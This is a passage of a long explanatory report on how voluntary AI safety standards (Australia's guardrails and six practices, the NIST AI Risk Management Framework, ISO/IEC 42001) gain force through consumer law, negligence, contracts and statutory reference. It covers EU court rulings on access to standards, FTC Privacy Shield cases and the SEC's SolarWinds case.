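# How voluntary AI safety standards gain legal force from consumer, privacy and procurement law

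## Three voluntary AI standards and what they ask

A voluntary AI standard is a published set of practices for building or using artificial intelligence. Some standards come from governments and others from international standards bodies. They cover matters such as who in a company is responsible for an AI system, how staff test it before release, and what they tell the people it affects. A company does not break the law merely by ignoring a voluntary standard, and no regulator can fine it for that alone.

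Governments nonetheless point firms to these standards as a way of controlling serious risks, and rely on other law to give them force. Australia's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), for example, states that it creates no new legal duties, then includes a table of general laws that could already apply to careless users of AI. Privacy law requires reasonable steps to protect personal information. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading statements about how an AI system performs. Negligence law may give a remedy to someone injured by a badly managed system. These existing laws are binding rules that legislatures and courts made for purposes other than AI safety. The table pairs each law with a kind of harm, such as an insecure system or biased output, but not with particular practices in the standard, so a reader cannot tell from the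 table which practices have legal weight.

Nobody can hold a firm to a demand too vague to breach, so what the standards contain matters. The three most relevant here are the Australian standard and its successor; the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. The Australian and NIST documents are free to read, and neither offers certification. Firms have to pay to read ISO/IEC 42001 and pay more to be certified against it.

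### Australia's ten guardrails and six practices

The department published its standard on 5 September 2024. The core is a set of ten "guardrails", which the department describes as continuing activities and not one-off checks. In plain words, an organisation that adopts the standard undertakes to:

1. name the people who answer for its use of AI, train them, plan how to obey the law, and publish the arrangement;
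2. find, assess and reduce the risks of its AI systems, and keep doing so;
3. secure those systems, and know the quality and origin of the data they use;
4. test systems before release and monitor them afterwards;
5. keep a human able to step in;
6. tell people when AI makes a decision, when they are dealing with AI, and when AI produced what they see;
7. give affected people a way to challenge how it uses AI and what comes of it;
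8. share information about data, models and systems with other firms in the supply chain;
9. keep records from which an outsider could check all this;
10. consult the people whom its systems affect, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

An organisation has fully adopted the standard only if it adopts all ten guardrails. The guardrails apply to everyone in the AI supply chain, but most of the detail is for deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system to provide a product or service. Most Australian businesses in the field are deployers, and the department heard in consultation that they needed guidance most. Developers, who build the systems, were to get fuller material in a later version.

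The standard often uses the word "must", although it is voluntary. Organisations "must" keep records and give affected people a process for contesting decisions. It uses this language because the department aligned the first nine guardrails closely with mandatory ones that the government was then proposing for high-risk uses. The department also told firms to read the standard as a sign of what future legislation might look like.

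On 21 October 2025 the government put six practices in place of the ten guardrails. The author this time was the National AI Centre, which the government established in 2021 and which sits inside the same department. Bloch, Guyot and Griffith, in *Governance doesn't stand still*, a note for clients of the law firm Allens, describe the new guidance as an update that replaces the standard. The department's own notice has the softer verb "evolves". The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) lists the practices as follows:

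1. Decide who is accountable, for each system and across the supply chain.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly, which includes consulting affected people and hearing their complaints.
3. Measure and manage risks.
4. Share essential information, both with users and with other firms, and keep a register of every AI system.
5. Test and monitor, a practice that also takes in data governance and cybersecurity.
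6. Maintain human control, up to and including shutting a system down.

The centre says it carried over every practice from the 2024 standard, and it provides a table matching the old practices to the new ones. The audience changed most. Developers now have their own entries, and the guidance comes in two versions, "Foundations" for small firms and beginners, and "Implementation practices" for governance professionals and technical staff. The landing page for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) also has templates for an AI policy and an AI register, and a screening tool for deciding how much oversight a system needs.

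An organisation has to rely on its own documents to show that it follows the guidance. The register is the most useful of these, because the centre wants it to record each system's accountable person, risk assessment, acceptance criteria and test results in enough detail to support later conformance assessments. A customer can ask to see these records, but an outsider without access to them has to take the organisation's word that it follows the guidance.

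Complying with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) may not ensure that a business complies with international laws, although the department says on the standard's web page that it will. The department's reason is that the standard's language matches international standards. But the two international models on which it mainly drew, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, are themselves voluntary, and in the standard itself the department warns that firms may separately have to obey other countries' laws.

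### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST, the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards, to write the *AI Risk Management Framework*. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to the framework's resource-centre edition. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

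Its audience is wider than Australia's was in 2024. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is for any organisation, of any size and in any sector, that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. The first part explains how to think about risk and names the qualities of a trustworthy system, among them that it is valid and reliable, safe, secure, explainable and fair. The second part, the "Core", sorts the work into four functions:

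- **Govern** covers the policies, responsibilities and culture that the other functions depend on, and it applies across the whole organisation.
- **Map** means establishing what a particular system is for, where people will use it and whom it could harm.
- **Measure** means testing and tracking the risks that the mapping turned up.
- **Manage** means deciding what to do about them, in what order and with what resources.

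NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, most of which describe an outcome for the organisation to reach and leave the method open. Users or NIST can write a "profile", which selects and adapts parts of the Core for a particular setting or purpose. The best known is the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, in which NIST identifies risks particular to systems that generate text, images and other content, and proposes actions for each. In April 2026, NIST announced on the overview page of its *AI Risk Management Framework* that it planned to write a profile for operators of critical infrastructure.

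Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is still the one to cite, though in August 2026 NIST described a revision as in progress. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 had instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). NIST retitled its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, last modified 30 September 2026), but the page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

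NIST does not certify anyone against the framework. A firm that claims to follow it can produce its own profile, or a document that records what the firm does about each subcategory. Firms that already hold an ISO certificate may use a "crosswalk", a table that matches the provisions of one standard to those of another, but these two standards match only loosely. *ISO 42001 assurance gap*, published by Tesseract Academy, a small private site, finds that a crosswalk from the NIST framework to ISO/IEC 42001 maps to a final draft of the ISO standard, not the published text. By the site's count, 202 of the crosswalk's references are to implementation guidance, 79 are to mandatory clauses, and none are to the controls that an ISO auditor would check one by one. On that evidence, a firm cannot treat work on one standard as proof that it meets the other.

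### ISO/IEC 42001 and the certificate behind it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It is a management-system standard, which means it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes but no performance level for its products. The "AI management system" it refers to is a set of policies, roles, objectives and procedures, not software.

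ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, so a company can add AI to a management system it already runs. Annex A lists AI-specific controls, 38 of them according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an anonymous reference site. The site also reported early in 2026 that no revision of the standard was due that year. An organisation decides which controls its risks call for and records its choice in a "statement of applicability", with reasons for any it leaves out. The auditor works from that statement, so the organisation partly determines what it is audited against.

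KPMG describes an audit in two stages. The auditor first reads the organisation's documents, then checks whether it does what they describe. Surveillance audits follow in the second and third years. Auditdata (2026), a company in Copenhagen, holds a certificate from April 2026 for its use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes, in line with a statement of applicability dated 12 March 2026. The certificate states that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so a buyer cannot take it as proof that Auditdata's products are safe. Much the same applies to the certificate that Sekuro, an Australian security firm, gained that month. BSI, the British standards body, which is also a certifier, reported that the assessment found strong leadership involvement and well-defined governance arrangements, but neither finding shows how any AI system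 behaves.

Accreditation is meant to give people a reason to trust certifiers. An accreditation body, usually one per country, examines certifiers and confirms that they are competent and impartial. Britain has UKAS, the Netherlands has the RvA, and the United States has ANAB. DQS, a certifier that ANAB has accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, says the accreditation covers competence, impartiality and consistent auditing practice. Accreditation bodies belong to the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), through which they recognise one another's work, so a certificate from one country counts in another. A firm can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited body, and the word "certified" alone does not show whether the certifier was accredited.

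ISO and IEC did not publish ISO/IEC 42006 until July 2025. It adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems to the general rules for certifiers in ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025). In the nineteen months before that, the general rules existed, but no standard defined what an auditor of AI governance in particular had to know. Tesseract Academy therefore overstates the gap when it describes the period as a time of certificates with no scheme behind them. BSI announced accreditation from UKAS and the RvA in November 2025 and from ANAB in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). Buyers can check a certificate in CertSearch, a database that IAF (2025) promotes as a tool for procurement departments. According to Tesseract Academy, users cannot list all the certificates that a given certifier has issued, so the database helps to verify a supplier's claim but not to survey the market.

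Certifiers quote each client separately, mostly by the number of days the audit will take. The client pays again for each surveillance audit, and also pays for the staff time needed to write and run the system. ISO charges for the text of its standards too, including 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006 alone.

The number of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 is uncertain and almost certainly small. ISO's yearly census did not yet cover the standard in 2024; Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives totals for sixteen standards, including 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, but does not list ISO/IEC 42001. NovelVista, a training vendor, estimates about 350 certified organisations for 2026, which is at best accurate to an order of magnitude. Far more organisations claim some commitment to the standard. BSI cites a figure of 26% for those who say their organisation is taking steps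 to align with it. Aligning requires no audit, so a company can declare it itself.

### One demand, three wordings: testing before deployment

All three standards include testing a system before people rely on it. Testing comes closer than any other part of the standards to a requirement about the AI itself rather than its paperwork, so it is a fair way to judge how specific they are.

The Australian standard of 2024 was the most demanding. Under guardrail 4, an organisation writes acceptance criteria that are "specific, objective and verifiable", and ties each one to a harm identified in its risk assessment. It states the threshold at which it will consider that harm adequately controlled, and records its reasons for choosing it. It then draws up a plan to test every criterion, using data that was not used to train the system. For general-purpose systems such as chatbots, it adds red teaming,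 in which testers try to make the system misbehave. The accountable person authorises release once the system has met all the criteria.

The 2025 guidance has shorter steps for testing before deployment. The organisation defines "clear acceptance criteria" that reflect the system's intended use and its risks, tests the system, documents the outcome, and obtains written authorisation "based on test results". These steps no longer require a system to pass every criterion before release, so an accountable person could presumably approve one that failed some, provided the file contained a rationale. If a supplier did the testing, the organisation asks for the methods and results and checks them against its own criteria.

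Under NIST's measure function, the expected outcome is that the organisation demonstrates that a system it is about to deploy is valid and reliable, and that the remaining risk is within a tolerance the organisation sets itself. ISO/IEC 42001 specifies even less. Under one Annex A control, the organisation defines and documents how it will verify and validate its systems, and specifies criteria for doing so. The auditor looks for evidence that the criteria exist and that staff applied them.

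Suppose two companies each buy a tool that shortlists job applicants. One accepts a gap of at most one percentage point between the rates at which the tool selects equally qualified men and women. The other sets its limit at ten points, writes down a reason, runs the test and finds a gap of nine. Both could follow any of these standards. The Australian documents are the strictest for the second company, since it has to justify its limit in terms of harm to people, but even they don't set a maximum gap.

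The National AI Centre gives developers of the most capable models a longer list of tests but no firmer threshold for passing them. It tells them to run safety evaluations that scale with a model's capabilities, with examples that include offensive hacking and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It does not specify a result at which a developer should hold a model back. One reason is that nobody can evaluate every possible use of a general-purpose system, as the centre acknowledges, and a fixed threshold for one use may be meaningless for another.

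The pass mark therefore has to come from another source, such as a statute. If a rejected applicant sued the second company for sex discrimination, the court would apply the test in the discrimination statute, whatever threshold the company had chosen. The company's record of its acceptance criteria could be used as evidence against it, because the record would show that managers had measured the gap and accepted it.

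## What a voluntary standard can borrow from law

A voluntary standard can gain enforcement and legitimacy from law, and it can have either without the other. Enforcement means that someone can penalize a firm for ignoring the standard. Legitimacy means that people accept the standard as the right measure of good practice.

The AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, have legitimacy but almost no enforcement. The OECD adopted them in 2019 and updated them in 2024 after wide consultation, according to *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from BIICL, a London institute for comparative law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the principles have 47 adherents and the G20's endorsement. But a company that disregards them faces no penalty.

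A standard written into law can keep its legal force even after a court finds it faulty. An EU directive caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette emissions and prescribes ISO methods for measuring them. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking challenged those methods. The Rotterdam District Court agreed with the foundation, finding that the methods take too little account of how smokers partly block the filter. In April 2026 the EU's highest court held that the foundation nonetheless could not insist on a different method, so the ISO methods still determine whether a cigarette is lawful (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026).

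The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* reports that non-binding AI programmes were more effective when they had a credible indirect means of enforcement and were seen as legitimate. Most AI standards start out without either. About two-thirds of the 634 programmes in the paper's database had no public mechanism for making sure they delivered what they promised. That count covers only mechanisms within the programmes, so it doesn't show how much enforcement existing law could add from outside.

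### The four legal routes

According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in Australia*, Australia's six practices create no independent cause of action, so nobody can sue a firm merely for departing from them. Any consequence has to come through some other rule, by one of four legal routes.

A *representation* is a statement to customers, investors or the public. If a firm says that it follows a standard and does not, the statement may be unlawful because it misleads people. This legal risk comes from making the statement, so a firm that follows the same practices without mentioning the standard does not take it on.

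An open-ended legal duty uses general words, such as "reasonable steps" or "reasonable care", and a court or regulator has to decide what those words required in a particular case. It may look to a published standard for evidence of what careful firms do, even if the firm in question never adopted the standard or heard of it.

A customer can make compliance with a standard a term of its contract with a supplier. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) notes that companies in older industries, such as Nike, Apple and Walmart, use supply contracts to impose rules on quality, workplace safety and child labour in countries where regulation is weak. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources included procurement guidance in its 2024 standard so that buyers could bind AI suppliers to its guardrails by contract.

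A legislature can name a standard, or a class of standards, in a statute and give it legal effect. The statute may make the standard compulsory. It may instead offer a safe harbour, which protects a defendant who meets stated conditions, or a presumption of conformity, under which a firm that follows the standard is treated as having met the legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. Some statutes automatically follow the latest version of a standard, so a standards body can change the legal position without a new vote by the legislature.

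How much force each of these routes gives a standard depends on what triggers it, who can act, what the penalty or reward is, and what exactly gets checked.

| Route | Trigger | Who can act | Penalty or reward | What gets checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | A misleading statement | A regulator; often customers, investors or competitors | Fines, damages, orders to stop or correct the statement | Whether the firm's words matched its conduct |
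| Open-ended duty | Usually an injury, a data breach or an investigation | A regulator or an injured person, depending on the law | Penalties or damages | Whether the firm acted reasonably, with the standard as evidence |
| Contract | Breach of a term | The other party to the contract | Damages, termination, loss of future business | Whatever the clause specifies |
| Statutory reference | The event named in the statute | A regulator, or a defendant who claims the protection | A penalty, or the gain or loss of a defence or presumption | Conformity with the standard, so far as the statute requires it |

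The last column matters as much as the penalties, which firms and their advisers tend to ask about. A large fine for a misleading statement does little to encourage testing if the statement never mentioned testing.

### A firm that quietly stops

Suppose an Australian lender adopts the six practices for a model that scores loan applications. It says on its website that it monitors the model continuously for errors and attacks. A year later it cuts the monitoring team to save money, but tells nobody and leaves the website unchanged.

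From that day the website is wrong, and a consumer regulator could act on it without waiting for a borrower to lose money. The exact wording matters, because a claim to be merely "guided by" the practices would be harder to prove false. If the lender deleted the page on the day the monitoring ended, it would mislead no later reader, although it might still have to correct what it had told existing customers.

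An open-ended duty could go unenforced for years. If an attacker then stole applicants' details through the model, the privacy regulator would ask whether the lender had taken reasonable steps to protect those details. The lender's own records would count against it by showing that managers knew of a precaution and dropped it. If the lender had instead dropped its consultations with community groups, that would probably be irrelevant to the theft.

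A bank that funds the loans might have required the six practices by contract. If so, it could claim damages or perhaps end the arrangement, but without a right to audit, it might never learn of the change. The borrowers are not parties to that contract and generally could not enforce it.

If a statute gave lenders a defence for following a named standard, the lender would lose that defence for the period after the monitoring stopped. This would cost it nothing unless somebody made a claim. If the statute accepted a certificate as sufficient proof of compliance, the lender might keep the defence until the auditor's next yearly visit.

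All four routes are therefore weak at detecting lapses. The lender holds the register and test results that would reveal the lapse, and a regulator or customer usually has no reason to ask for them until there is a complaint, a leak or an accident.

### Soft law, co-regulation and incorporation by reference

Voluntary standards are a form of soft law, which Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* defines as instruments that set substantive expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce, such as private standards, professional guidelines and codes of conduct. A legal route is a way binding law uses such an instrument, so the same instrument may have several routes or none.

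Marchant also proposes enforcement by parties other than the state, such as insurers. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want insurers to consider which standards auditors have checked an applicant against, and suggest that some standards might become a minimum condition for cover. Refusing cover counts as enforcement because it puts the applicant at a disadvantage. But it is a commercial decision, and insurance gives a standard legal force only when the insurer writes that standard into the policy.

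A regulator's guidance can also carry more weight than its legal form suggests. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined rules on general-purpose AI in places that host no leading developer. They found 181 recommendations, only 32 of which had an enforcement route. But an expert reviewer told them that a financial firm in the United Arab Emirates risks its licence if it ignores the central bank's guidance, and a Japanese interviewee said that firms there read ministry guidance as "obey" because of pressure from procurement. This testimony comes from a few experts and doesn't measure compliance, but it suggests that a regulator with existing power over a firm can give force to a document that isn't formally binding.

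Schwab and colleagues also excluded court interpretations from their count of 32, so their data cannot show how often judges use a standard to decide what was reasonable or whether a claim to follow the standard was misleading.

In co-regulation, an industry body typically drafts a code, and a regulator approves and enforces it. In Australia, for example, the eSafety Commissioner can register industry codes for online safety and require companies to comply with them. The six practices lack this status because no regulator has registered them as a code.

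Incorporation by reference is closer to the fourth route. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any law or regulation that refers to a standard. Lawyers often use it more narrowly, for a law that makes the standard's text part of the binding rule, as the EU did with the cigarette methods. Statutory reference includes such laws, as well as laws that leave the standard optional and reward firms for following it.

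### Where legitimacy comes from

Government authorship is the most obvious source of authority for a voluntary standard. Readers expect a ministry to know what regulators will want, and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources encouraged that expectation by presenting its standard as a sign of future legislation. In the same document, the department declines to guarantee that the contents are accurate or complete, accepts no liability for loss, and tells readers to get their own professional advice. A firm can therefore invoke the government's name but cannot hold the government to the guidance. Government authorship also exposes a standard to political pressure. The White House, for example, told NIST which subjects to remove from its framework.

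Standards bodies rely on procedure instead. Under ISO's rules, a standard needs consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, but not unanimity. This has helped ISO/IEC 42001 stand out. Faveri and colleagues cite a database of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and single out ISO/IEC 42001 and the OECD principles as efforts that seem to have won acceptance over their competitors. Few organisations seem to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so acceptance of that standard can only mean recognition.

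A newer standard can gain standing from an established one through a crosswalk, which maps the provisions of one to those of the other. The benefit depends on how closely they match, and the crosswalk from NIST's framework to ISO/IEC 42001 is based on a draft of the ISO text. A crosswalk can also become less useful over time. Faveri and colleagues reported in 2025 that European standards bodies and ISO/IEC were collaborating less, so a firm that has aligned its work with an ISO standard cannot assume that a European one will have the same requirements.

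The legitimacy most valuable to a firm comes from a claim that the standard fits the law, because the firm can then expect that following the standard will reduce its legal risk. The Australian government made such a claim in unusually strong terms.

### Does compliance with the Australian standard mean compliance with "international laws"?

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources tells businesses on the web page for its 2024 standard that they "can be sure" that if they comply with it, "they will also comply with international laws". The sentence was still there after the department updated the page in December 2025, by which time the six practices had replaced the guardrails.

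"International laws" literally means treaties. Schwab and colleagues identify only one binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. It binds the states that ratify it, which implement it through their own laws and have some choice over how to treat the private sector. The treaty therefore contains little that a company must comply with directly. The department more likely meant the laws of other countries, and the claim is wrong about those.

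New York City's Local Law 144 is a counterexample. As Faveri and colleagues describe it, the law bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within a year of its use. An Australian firm recruiting in New York could follow guardrail 4 by writing acceptance criteria, having its own staff test the tool against them and recording the results, and still break the city's law because it had not used an independent auditor.

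EU law raises a more basic difficulty because it bans some uses of AI outright. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the draft AI Act prohibited certain systems for social scoring and biometrics. The final Act kept prohibitions of this kind. A banned scoring system would be illegal even if the firm assessed its risks, named an accountable manager and kept perfect records.

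Under a process standard, a firm finds its risks, chooses its criteria and documents its work. A statute can also forbid a result or a whole category of product, or require a filing with a specific authority by a set date. A standard could guarantee compliance with foreign law only if it contained all such rules for every country where the firm operates and someone updated it whenever a rule changed. The department bases its claim on wording that matches international standards, but that wording does not supply those rules.

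A legislature can give a voluntary standard legal effect, within limits. In the EU, the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write "harmonised" standards and publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal to each one it accepts. Ho-Dac explains that a high-risk AI system that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard must state which requirements it covers. The Australian standard has no such status in EU law.

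It would be fair to say that tests and records made for the Australian standard may save a firm work when it has to comply with a foreign statute. The government's wording is stronger. A firm that copied it into its sales material would be making its own representation, and pointing to the government as the source might not be a good defence.

### Standards bodies as lawmakers

Few people mind who wrote a voluntary standard until a court or statute gives it legal effects. Ho-Dac, a volunteer expert on France's AI standards committee, describes unease among academics and civil society that private, non-binding rules can become part of EU law without democratic debate or full publication in the Official Journal.

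One objection is that companies with products at stake can pay staff to attend years of drafting meetings, while a small charity may not be able to. The usual reply is that the committees need people who understand the technology. That is a good reply for questions such as how to measure a model's error rate, but a weaker one for how many loan applicants a lender may wrongly refuse, which an engineer is no better placed to decide than anyone else. Ho-Dac observes that standards work has traditionally recorded the technical state of the art, not analysed human rights. She wants committees to bring in human rights expertise, while others would leave rights to the EU's political institutions. ISO/IEC 42001 avoids much of the argument by setting no thresholds, but companies then choose their own and can profit from lenient ones.

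Critics also object that no parliament votes on the text of a standard. Parliaments do vote on the statutes that refer to standards, and the EU adds further checks. The Commission assesses harmonised standards, member states and the European Parliament can object to them, and the EU courts can rule on them. Open-ended duties have no equivalent procedure, so a judge could interpret "reasonable steps" in light of a standard that no legislature has considered. The judge could also decide that the standard was too weak and ignore it, which is a different kind of safeguard.

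Defenders add that standards bodies work faster than legislatures and put drafts out for public comment. The record on speed is mixed. Faveri and colleagues find that soft law on AI has developed far more quickly than hard law, but ISO and IEC published the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors nineteen months after the standard itself. Comment periods let outsiders point out mistakes but don't give them a vote, and they help only people who know that a draft exists and have time to read it.

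None of these replies addresses the paywall. Standards bodies sell their texts, and the sales help pay for their work. But if a text has legal effects, people may have to buy a copy to learn what the law requires of them or of the companies they deal with.

### The Public.Resource.Org ruling

Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, brought that problem to the EU courts. They had asked the Commission for free access to four harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused in January 2019, relying on a rule that protects commercial interests, including intellectual property. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal, as the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights records in *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment*.

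The Court reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that a firm that follows one gains a presumption of conformity. People therefore have an interest in reading the standards that can override the publisher's commercial interest. The Court also connected access with legitimacy, saying that transparency helps to ensure that the administration "enjoys greater legitimacy" and is more accountable to citizens.

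Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, calls the decision a landmark, but the parties disagreed at once about its reach. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC titled their 2024 statement *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question*. According to Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024), lawyers for the applicants predicted a "full reset" of the European system because national bodies could hardly go on selling documents that the Commission had to give away. The practical response so far looks smaller. National standards bodies set up platforms to provide access, as IBF Solutions reports in *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'*, and the Court has left copyright alone.

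The ruling concerned harmonised European standards, and ISO and IEC have tried to have their international standards treated differently. In December 2024 they sued the Commission over disclosure. According to the notice of *Case T-631/24* (2025) in the Official Journal of the European Union, they argued that the Commission had not consulted them or assessed whether the public interest in disclosure extended to international standards.

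The cigarette judgment of April 2026 went against the publishers on part of this issue. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that where EU legislation imposes obligations through ISO standards, the public must have access that is "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory" (*Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026*, 2026). The EU has to bear the cost. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment, again because it left copyright untouched. The anti-smoking foundation gained less because it had already read the official text, so it could not use the lack of publication to escape a method it considered wrong. Free access lets critics find faults in a standard, but a legislature or standards body still has to correct those faults.

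Both rulings also depend on a link between the standard and EU legislation. Neither a company's claim to follow ISO/IEC 42001 nor a private contract requiring compliance with it creates that link. A customer in Sydney who wants to check a supplier's claim against the text still has to buy a copy.

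## Public claims to follow a standard, and consumer law

A company that tells customers it follows a standard usually does so to win business. If the claim is false, a regulator can act under the ordinary law against misleading people in trade, without an AI statute.

A company that sells a tool for shortlisting job applicants might claim on its website that it follows the six practices in Australia's guidance, which include testing and monitoring systems. But it has never tested the tool, or it tested it once and then stopped. A regulator that suspects this first works out what an ordinary customer would understand the claim to mean. It then demands the company's records and compares them with that meaning. If they don't match, it asks a court to order the company to stop making the claim or correct it and, where the law allows, to pay a penalty.

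### What makes a statement misleading

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids a business, in trade or commerce, to engage in conduct that misleads or deceives, or is likely to. A court considers how the conduct would affect ordinary or reasonable members of its intended audience. The regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Section 4 covers promises about the future. If a company says it will audit every model next year, the statement counts as misleading unless the company had reasonable grounds for it at the time.

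Breaching section 18 can lead to an injunction or damages but not a penalty. To seek a penalty, the ACCC has to use a narrower provision, most often section 29, which lists particular kinds of false statement. These include false claims that services are of a particular standard or quality, or that a firm has an approval or affiliation. A company that claimed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate it never held would probably be making a false claim of approval or affiliation. It is less certain that section 29 covers a statement such as "We follow the six practices". The company could argue that the statement describes how it runs itself, not the quality of its tool. The ACCC would answer that customers read it as a reason to trust the tool. The ACCC's argument seems better, but no court appears to have decided the point for an AI standard.

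Australian courts have penalised false claims about meeting technical standards. In 2019 the Federal Court ordered Volkswagen to pay A$125 million for falsely representing that its diesel cars complied with Australian emissions standards. Those standards were compulsory and set numerical limits, so it was much easier to show that the cars failed them than it would be to show that a company had failed to "understand impacts and plan accordingly".

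In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defined deception in a 1983 policy statement, which it later summarised (FTC, 2016). A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or decide. The 1983 statement's examples include failure to perform promised services.

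Section 18 has no separate requirement of materiality, but that element could matter in a US case about a voluntary standard. A hospital comparing suppliers may well care whether one of them follows the NIST framework, while somebody who downloads a chatbot has probably never heard of NIST. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, so the company would have to show otherwise.

A first offence also costs less in the United States. Section 13(b) of the Act lets the FTC go straight to a federal court, but only for an injunction against present or future violations, as the Supreme Court held in 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). To get money for consumers, the FTC usually has to use another section with more conditions. A company that breaks an FTC order that is in force can owe civil penalties of more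 than $50,000 per violation, so the first case mainly serves to put the company under an order.

### Sixty cases about privacy schemes

The closest precedents for a false claim to follow a voluntary standard come from data protection. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries with weaker protection. American companies could receive this data by joining a scheme called Safe Harbor from 2000, or its replacement, Privacy Shield, from 2016. (Safe Harbor is unrelated to the safe harbour defences in some statutes.) According to Foley & Lardner's *FTC Steps up Enforcement Against False Claims of Participation*, joining Privacy Shield was voluntary because companies had other lawful ways to transfer data, but the FTC could use section 5 against those that made deceptive claims about it.

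A company joined Safe Harbor by certifying to the US Department of Commerce that it complied with seven privacy principles, including notice, security and access. It had to renew the certification every year, and many companies failed to. The law firm Hunton describes settlements with twelve companies that had let their certification lapse while their privacy policies, or the scheme's official mark on their websites, still presented them as "current" members. The settlements did not require proof that the companies had mishandled any data.

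The FTC brought 39 actions over Safe Harbor, according to the Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges*. The pace rose sharply. *Claiming Privacy Shield Participation on Your Website* lists ten settlements in the five years to 2013, fourteen in 2014 and fifteen in 2015. In 2017 the FTC brought its first three Privacy Shield cases, against companies that claimed to be certified but had never completed the process. By December 2019 it had brought 21 actions over Privacy Shield, for a total of sixty across the two schemes. The FTC could also get results without suing. In 2016 it sent warning letters to 28 companies about claiming to take part in a similar scheme for Asia-Pacific countries, and settled with only one.

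The settlements imposed no fines. In a group of four announced in December 2019, the companies agreed not to misrepresent their participation in Privacy Shield, or in any other privacy or security programme sponsored by a government or a self-regulatory or standard-setting organisation. A company under such an order that later falsely claimed to hold an ISO certificate for information security could therefore owe penalties. Hunton's *Four Companies Settle FTC Allegations Related to Privacy Shield Misrepresentations* reports that two of the four, Global Data Vault and TDARX, also had to keep applying the scheme's protections to the personal data they had collected as members, or return or delete it.

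These cases show that a company can be free to choose whether to join a scheme and still break the law by lying about it. They are weaker evidence that regulators will check what members actually do, because most concerned whether a company was a member, which an official could look up on the Commerce Department's list. A false claim to hold an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be nearly as easy to expose. But no list exists of companies that follow Australia's six practices or the NIST framework, so a regulator would have to examine a company's conduct to tell whether its claim was false.

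### SolarWinds and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, tried to do that in a case against SolarWinds, a software company. In 2020 attackers, widely thought to be from Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid malicious code in an update to the company's Orion software, which gave them potential access to thousands of customers' systems. In a "Security Statement" on its website, SolarWinds had described its password rules, access controls and how it developed software securely. It had also said there that it used the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary document separate from the AI framework but similar in form.

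In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for fraud. Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case on 18 July 2024 (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, *SolarWinds Dismissed*, 2025). He treated the security claims in press releases, blog posts and podcasts as "corporate puffery", praise too vague for anyone to rely on. He also rejected the SEC's argument that weak cybersecurity breached a duty to keep proper accounting controls, because those controls concern financial transactions.

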